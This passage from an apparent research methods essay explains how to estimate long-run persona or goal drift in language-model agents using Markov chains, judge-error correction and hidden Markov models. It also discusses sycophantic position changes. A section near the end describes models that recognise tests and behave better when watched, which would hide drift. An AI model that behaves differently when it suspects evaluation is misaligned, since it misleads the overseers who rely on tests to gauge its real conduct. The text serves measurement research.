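The formula requires the average spell lengths to be stable, but it doesn't require a constant hazard. The averages have to include later spells in A as well as the first, because a model that has already expressed B may return to it sooner. They also have to account for censoring, where a run ends before the model switches. If the hazard of leaving A is 0.02 per turn and every run stops at turn 20, the spells that end in a switch last about 10 turns on average, although the true average is 50.

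In the waiting task, eating the marshmallow ended the run, so no agent could reverse its choice. Tang and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first collapse, but they noticed that models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession. *Time-to-Inconsistency* analysed only the first wrong answer. The benchmark behind it, *Firm or Fickle?*, scores every round's answer, including those after a mistake, so its raw data could show how often models recover.

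*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports both the round in which a model first abandons its position and how many times it changes sides over five rounds. These two scores don't show how long the model stays on the other side. A model that gives way in round 2 and recovers in round 3 gets the same scores as one that gives way in round 2 and recovers in round 5, although the first spent one round on the other side and the second spent three.

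Labelling every turn avoids this problem. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classifies each of five replies as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal, and counts the moves between them. The most common were from neutral to agreement (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63). The estimate would also require counts of the moves back to neutral, and five turns are too few to observe long periods in one position.

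*ContextEcho* (2026) follows persona drift through much longer coding sessions, with up to 1,500 agent steps in one analysis. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The measurements continued after drift began, so they could also show whether a model returned to its original persona. Over the first five compactions of one session, drift in four Anthropic models rose about as often as it fell, and none of the four consistently returned.

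## How to estimate a long-run mixture

We can estimate a long-run mixture by starting many rollouts in different personas or goals, counting the moves between them, and finding the shares at which those moves balance. The arithmetic is easy, but it produces a mixture from almost any set of counts, even when no rollout ever switched persona or goal, so most of the work is setting up the rollouts and checking the result.

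Researchers who simulate molecules have a well-developed version of this method, called a Markov state model. They sort a protein's shapes into states, run many simulations, and combine the transitions into one matrix. *Markov models of molecular kinetics* (Prinz, Wu and colleagues, 2011) explains that each simulation only has to be long enough to settle within a state, which can take far less time than the whole process needs to reach its long-run mixture. Similarly, rollouts of a few hundred turns could in principle reveal a mixture that takes thousands of turns to reach. *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' views after two decades of work on these models and offers no consensus on how to build them.

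### Setting up the rollouts

The first step is to hold constant everything that could change the switching probabilities: the model version, temperature, system prompt, tools, stored memory and source of the user's messages. If a second model plays the user, its prompt has to stay constant too. The format of the history also matters, since Luo and Laban changed the measured drift just by relabelling who had written each message.

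The rule for compaction needs the same care. Suppose the slower two-state chain from the first section runs with a compaction every 500 turns, and each compaction has a 50% chance of returning a rollout in B to A. B's average share then falls from 17% to about 8%. Rollouts of 100 turns would miss this effect because they would contain no compaction. The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate matrix $K$ for the turns at which compaction happens. If $P$ is the matrix for ordinary turns and compaction follows every $m$ ordinary turns, the matrix for a full cycle is $P^m K$.

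Next, researchers should define the states in writing before they read the transcripts, because otherwise they may build categories around a few memorable oddities. The list needs a state for replies that fit none of the others. Prinz and colleagues found that adding states near the boundary between two long-lived ones makes a model more accurate. For personas, such a state might cover replies in which the assigned character is slipping but still recognisable.

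Every extra state requires more data, because a transition matrix with $n$ states has $n(n-1)$ independent probabilities. With three personas, there are six probabilities to estimate. If we also track two goals and how they interact with the personas, there are six combined states and 30 probabilities.

Rollouts should then start from several personas or goals that differ only in the early history and share the same system prompt. This gives data on states that rollouts from A rarely reach. The starting states don't have to match the long-run mixture, since each row of the matrix describes only what happens after a given state.

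A planted persona may still differ from one that the model reached by itself. Zuckerman points out in his contribution to the roundtable that an estimated transition probability depends on which situations within a state the data cover. For example, a planted history might put a model in a shallow form of B that it leaves easily. Researchers can leave out the first few turns after a planted history and compare return rates from planted and spontaneous spells in B.

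The judge, whether a person or a model, should label every turn, including those after the first switch. It should not be told how the rollout began or which turn it is reading, because expectations about drift could affect the labels.

### From counts to a mixture

Suppose 20 rollouts of 51 turns each produced the following 1,000 transitions between an assigned persona A and two others. These counts are invented.

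| From | To A | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 582 | 15 | 3 | 600 |
| B | 20 | 225 | 5 | 250 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 147 | 150 |

No rollout moved directly from C to A, but 150 turns are too few to conclude that this never happens. We can allow for unseen moves by adding a small number $\alpha$ to every count. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, the estimated probability is

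$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + \alpha}{\sum_k c_{ik} + n\alpha}$$

Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, call these additions "fake counts". They express what we assume before seeing any data, and they matter less as real counts accumulate. Bowman, another contributor to the roundtable, sets $\alpha$ to $1/n$, which is one-third here. This gives

$$\hat P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9689 & 0.0255 & 0.0055 \\ 0.0810 & 0.8977 & 0.0212 \\ 0.0022 & 0.0221 & 0.9757 \end{pmatrix}$$

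The long-run mixture $\pi$ is the set of shares that one more turn leaves unchanged:

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i \hat P_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_j = 1$$

The solution is 52% for A, 19% for B and 29% for C. C accounts for 15% of the turns in the data, but its long-run share is almost twice as large because rollouts rarely leave it.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects the answer:

| Added to each count | A | B | C |
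|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| 1/3 | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

C's share is the most sensitive because the data contain only three exits from C.

With many states, adding 1 to each count can badly distort the estimate. Suppose there are 50 persona labels, and 98 of 100 turns in one persona were followed by another turn in the same persona. Adding 1 to all 50 counts in that row lowers the estimated chance of staying from 98% to 66%, and the average stay from 50 turns to three. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (Trendelkamp-Schroer, Wu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a 101-state chain that takes about 200,000 steps on average to cross a bottleneck. Adding 1 to every count created false transitions that bypassed the bottleneck, and the estimated crossing time fell to about 2,000 steps.

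They also strongly discourage counting every transition both forwards and backwards. Some early studies of molecules did this to impose detailed balance, which language models need not satisfy. For the invented counts, it would cut C's estimated long-run share to 15%, because 15% of the recorded turns were in C.

The calculation fails if the rollouts never switch. Suppose 80 rollouts start in A, 20 start in B, and all of them stay where they started. If the same number is added to every count, the formulas give B a long-run share of 20%. If 50 had started in each persona, B's share would be 50%. Giangreco and Caflisch warn in the roundtable that mixtures calculated from simulations that are too short usually stay close to the mixture in the data, which depends on where the simulations began. A single long-run mixture is therefore worth reporting only if the observed moves connect the states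 in both directions. The invented counts meet this condition, because a rollout can return from C to A through B.

### How much information a rollout contains

We can estimate the uncertainty of the mixture by drawing many plausible transition matrices and solving each one for its long-run mixture. The usual method draws each row from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives most weight to probabilities near the observed frequencies and is wider when there are few counts. For the invented data, the middle 95% of the results for C's share runs from a little over 10% to more than 60%, so reporting only the estimate of 29% would be badly misleading.

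That interval assumes that the process is a Markov chain and that all rollouts share one matrix. The bootstrap is safer. It resamples whole rollouts with replacement and repeats the full calculation for each resample, which allows for rollouts that behave differently. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach, pooling agents' actions from ten simulated worlds into one chain and then estimating the chain again for each world to see how much the probabilities vary. It leaves out states with fewer than 20 visits. Even with 20 visits, a move that never occurred could have a probability of up to 14%.

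Treating turns as independent would make the uncertainty look much too small. In a two-state chain with persistence $\lambda$, a long rollout of $N$ turns tells us as much about the long-run share as about

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

independent turns. In the faster chain from the first section, $\lambda$ is 0.88, so 1,000 turns are worth about 64 independent ones. The margin of error on B's share of 17% is then about nine percentage points, compared with about two if we wrongly treat the turns as independent.

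In the slower chain, $\lambda$ is 0.9988, so 1,000 turns provide less information than one independent observation. That chain would need about 106,000 turns to provide as much information as the faster chain does in 1,000.

### The Chapman–Kolmogorov check

If the labels form a Markov chain, the one-turn matrix also predicts what happens over longer gaps. The Chapman–Kolmogorov check compares those predictions with transitions counted directly:

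$$\hat P(k) \approx \hat P(1)^k$$

where $\hat P(k)$ contains the probabilities of moving between states in $k$ turns. A recent study of lithium transport, *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields*, calls the check central to the theory of Markov state models.

With a gap of two turns, we square the one-turn matrix. In the invented example, a rollout in B can be in B again two turns later by staying there, or by visiting A or C in between:

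$$0.8977^2 + 0.0810 \times 0.0255 + 0.0212 \times 0.0221 \approx 0.81$$

We would then count how many of the turns in B had B again two turns later. With about 250 turns in B, a share from 76% to 86% would be consistent with the prediction.

Prinz and colleagues warn against stopping at two turns, because small errors can grow over longer gaps. We can see this in the process from the theory section, where B has a shallow and a deep form. Suppose the judge records both forms as B, and we fit a two-state chain to very long rollouts. The table gives the chance that a rollout now in B will be in B at a later turn.

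| Turns later | Predicted by the two-state chain | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 89% | 90% |
| 10 | 58% | 79% |
| 50 | 27% | 57% |
| 500 | 26% | 26% |

We would need roughly 1,700 independent visits to B to detect the difference at a gap of two turns, but only about 15 at ten turns. By 500 turns the difference has vanished, because with this much data even the wrong chain has the right long-run share. The most useful gaps are therefore longer than one turn but shorter than the mixing time.

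When a chain fails, one remedy is to use a longer step. A matrix estimated over ten-turn steps predicts 40% at 50 turns, closer to the true 57%. Another remedy is to split B into more states, for example by how long the current spell in B has lasted. A third is to let the next state depend on several earlier ones, but with three personas this requires 18 probabilities for two turns of memory and 54 for three. Strelioff and colleagues compare such chains by how probable each makes the data, averaged over all the values its probabilities could take, which penalises unnecessary memory.

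The full text in a model's context window can form a Markov chain even when the persona labels don't. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) makes the same distinction for molecules. Calculating a long-run mixture is equivalent to applying the transition matrix infinitely many times, so it relies on the Markov property over gaps far longer than any in the data.

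The last test therefore needs new, longer rollouts that were not used in the fit. For the invented matrix, the effect of the starting persona halves about every 22 turns. When rollouts start in C, C's expected share takes about 140 turns to come within one percentage point of its long-run value, but the original rollouts lasted only 51 turns. New rollouts of 300 turns, started from all three personas, would test the prediction directly. Fifty of them would measure C's share at turn 300 to within about 13 percentage points.

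Researchers should compare the prediction with individual rollouts as well as with the average. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fits a two-state chain to agreement and disagreement between conversation partners, and the chain's predictions closely match the average agreement at each turn. But the average can match even if the partners always agree in some conversations and never agree in others.

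### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge with modest error rates can greatly exaggerate a rare persona. Suppose B's true share is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of the turns in B but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The recorded share is

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%$$

If we know the error rates, we can reverse this. Let $p$ be the recorded share, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the fraction of true cases it catches) and $q_0$ its specificity (the fraction of other turns it correctly leaves unflagged). The corrected share is

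$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

which is 0.017/0.85, or 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for language-model judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Researchers estimate those rates by having people label a sample of the same turns.

The human-labelled sample has to be large for rare personas. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, labelling 200 turns in B and 200 outside it would leave a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the 2% share, no matter how many turns the judge labels. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,400 human-labelled turns outside B, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide which kind of turn needs more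 labels.

The error rates may also differ between settings. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could reverse their ranking.

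In a drift study, the judge may become less accurate as conversations grow longer. If its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 8% while B's true share stayed at 2%, a correction based on the early rate would estimate B's share in the late turns at 5.5%. This error would look like drift, so the human-labelled sample should include both early and late turns.

Correcting B's estimated share for the judge's errors doesn't correct the number of switches. Suppose a rollout enters B with probability 0.002 per turn and leaves with probability 0.098, so that B's share is 2% and the average spell in B lasts about ten turns. In 1,000 turns there are about four real switches. If the judge's errors are independent from turn to turn, the labels contain about 100 switches, and the average spell in B appears to last 1.3 turns.

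A hidden Markov model can correct this. It assumes that the true persona $s_t$ follows a Markov chain we can't see, and that each label $y_t$ depends only on the true persona at that turn. If $\mu$ gives the starting probabilities and $E_{s,y}$ is the chance that the judge gives label $y$ when the persona is $s$, then

$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_T) = \sum_{s_1,\ldots,s_T} \mu_{s_1} E_{s_1,y_1} \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_{s_{t-1}s_t} E_{s_t,y_t}$$

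Fitting the model means finding the matrix $P$ that makes the observed labels most probable. The fitted model then uses the labels around each label to estimate how likely it is to be correct. In this example, a single B label between two A labels has about a 1% chance of being correct, while the middle of three B labels in a row has a 99% chance.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that Baum–Welch, the standard fitting method, often converged slowly and unreliably (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*). Fixing $E$ at the error rates from the human-labelled sample leaves fewer quantities to estimate and should help.

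*Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) suggests testing such a model through its relaxation time, the time it takes the effect of the starting state to fade to about 37% of its initial size. If a chain's persistence over $k$ turns is $\lambda_k$, its relaxation time is $-k/\ln\lambda_k$, which should be the same for every $k$. In the example, an ordinary chain fitted to the judge's labels gives 0.6 turns at $k=1$, 3.9 at $k=10$ and 7.4 at $k=50$. The true value is 9.5 turns, which a correct hidden Markov model should give at every $k$.

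Labelling errors may have affected published estimates. Simhi and colleagues labelled replies by searching for typical phrases, and a manual review of 900 examples found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong. The persistence calculated from their results is 0.57, and the long-run refusal share is 77%. If the same error rate applied to their refusal data, and the errors were independent and equally common in both directions, the true persistence would be about 0.86.

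A hidden Markov model can't correct errors that persist. If a judge mistakes a long joke for hostility, it may give the wrong label for ten turns in a row, and the model will count those turns as a real spell in B. People could catch these errors by reviewing some of the longest spells.

### Differences between rollouts

A pooled share of 20% for B can mean that one rollout in five is always in B and the others never are, or that every rollout spends a fifth of its time there. The risks for a job of 1,000 turns differ between the two cases. In the first, there is a 20% chance that the agent spends the whole job in B. In the second, with a persistence of 0.88, the chance of even 100 consecutive turns in B is below 0.1%. But almost every job in the second case includes some time in B, which is worse if a single bad action is enough to cause harm.

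The spread of B's share across rollouts distinguishes the two cases. With 1,000-turn rollouts that all follow the same chain, the standard deviation should be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{64}} = 0.05$$

If one rollout in five is always in B and the others never are, the standard deviation of B's share across rollouts is 0.40. A histogram of B's share in each rollout would clearly distinguish this case from one in which every rollout spends about a fifth of its time in B.

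Smaller differences between rollouts can look like memory. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user's personality can make successive emotional states look related, even if one doesn't cause the next. Similarly, suppose half the rollouts express persona B in 5% of turns and the other half in 35%, and each turn is independent of the last. In the pooled data, B then follows 31% of B turns but only 17% of A turns. A model that gives each rollout its own switching probabilities, drawn from a common distribution, would avoid mistaking this difference for memory.

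Running each starting history several times helps explain the spread. If repeats of the same history agree but different histories give different results, the task or the early turns probably matter. If repeats of the same history diverge and stay apart, chance events early in the rollout may have a lasting effect, as they do in the urn models.

### Rare states

A persona that appears once in 10,000 turns takes a lot of sampling to measure directly. In the roundtable, Voelz describes the same difficulty for a protein. Its unfolded state is about 0.0002 times as common as its folded state, so even if it refolds a million times per second, researchers would need a very long simulation, covering about five milliseconds of simulated time, to see it unfold once.

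Seeing no switches gives an upper limit on how often they happen. If rollouts from A spend 300,000 turns there without ever entering B, the probability of entering is probably below 1 in 100,000 per turn. B's share could still be large if rollouts stay there for long enough:

| Average stay in B | Upper limit on B's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.01% |
| 1,000 turns | 1% |
| 10,000 turns | 9% |

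We can measure how long the model stays in B on average by starting rollouts there, without waiting for the model to enter B by itself. This is often the method that takes the least compute to show that a rare persona doesn't matter in the long run.

The probability of entering B is easier to measure when B has a recognisable first stage. Suppose a model starts to slip once in 100 turns, and one slip in 100 leads to B. Seeing 100 entries directly would take about a million turns. We could instead save the first 100 slips, which takes about 10,000 turns, and continue each one 100 times. If each continuation lasts ten turns, we would see about 100 entries in 110,000 turns total. These entries are less informative than 100 independent ones, because they come from only 100 slips and some slips may lead to B much more often than others.

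*Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) combines ordinary simulations of molecules with biased ones that visit rare states more often. It uses detailed balance to infer how often a molecule enters a state from how often it leaves. To use this method with three or more personas, we would first have to show that detailed balance holds.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of test rollouts as tests and never expresses B in those, a measured share of 2% for B across all test rollouts corresponds to 5% in the rollouts the model takes to be real.

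Long tests also give the model more chances to detect that it is being tested. Suppose it has a 1% chance per turn of detecting the test, always stays in A afterwards, and would otherwise spend 10% of its time in B. By turn 200, it will have detected the test in 87% of rollouts, and the measured share of B will have fallen to 1.3%, which would look like a recovery from drift.

To check whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can copy the conversation at several points and ask the copy. Asking in the original rollout could alert the model. Even the copy may suspect a test without saying so. Researchers can also replay real requests, with permission and with private details removed, and check whether the switching rates match those from artificial requests. If they differ, the rates from real requests are the better guide to deployment.

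### What to report when there is no single mixture

Sometimes no single long-run mixture exists, or rollouts are too short to reach it. It is then better to report B's share at a stated turn, or its average share over a job of stated length, with separate figures for each starting state. The slower two-state chain has a long-run share of 17%, but a job of 1,000 turns gives quite different results:

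| Start | Share of B at turn 1,000 | Average share of B over the job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 7% |
| B | 42% | 65% |

If a rollout can enter a state it never leaves, the useful figures are the probability of ending in each such state and the average time to reach one. Survival curves can show when rollouts first enter such a state.

When switching probabilities change with context length, researchers can estimate separate matrices for different ranges of length. If $p_0$ contains the starting probabilities and $P_t$ is the matrix that applies at turn $t$, then

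$$p_T = p_0 P_1 P_2 \cdots P_T$$

gives the probabilities at turn $T$ without assuming that the process ever settles. Comparing the ranges needs plenty of switches. Ten switches in 1,000 early turns and 20 in 1,000 late turns could easily differ by chance, even if every turn were independent, whereas 100 and 200 would be hard to explain that way.

Results by type of user also require a separate matrix for each type. A company could report a share for each type, then average the shares, weighted by its current traffic.

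Researchers should publish the table of counts alongside whichever figures they choose. In the invented example, readers could then see that C's 29% share depends on three exits.
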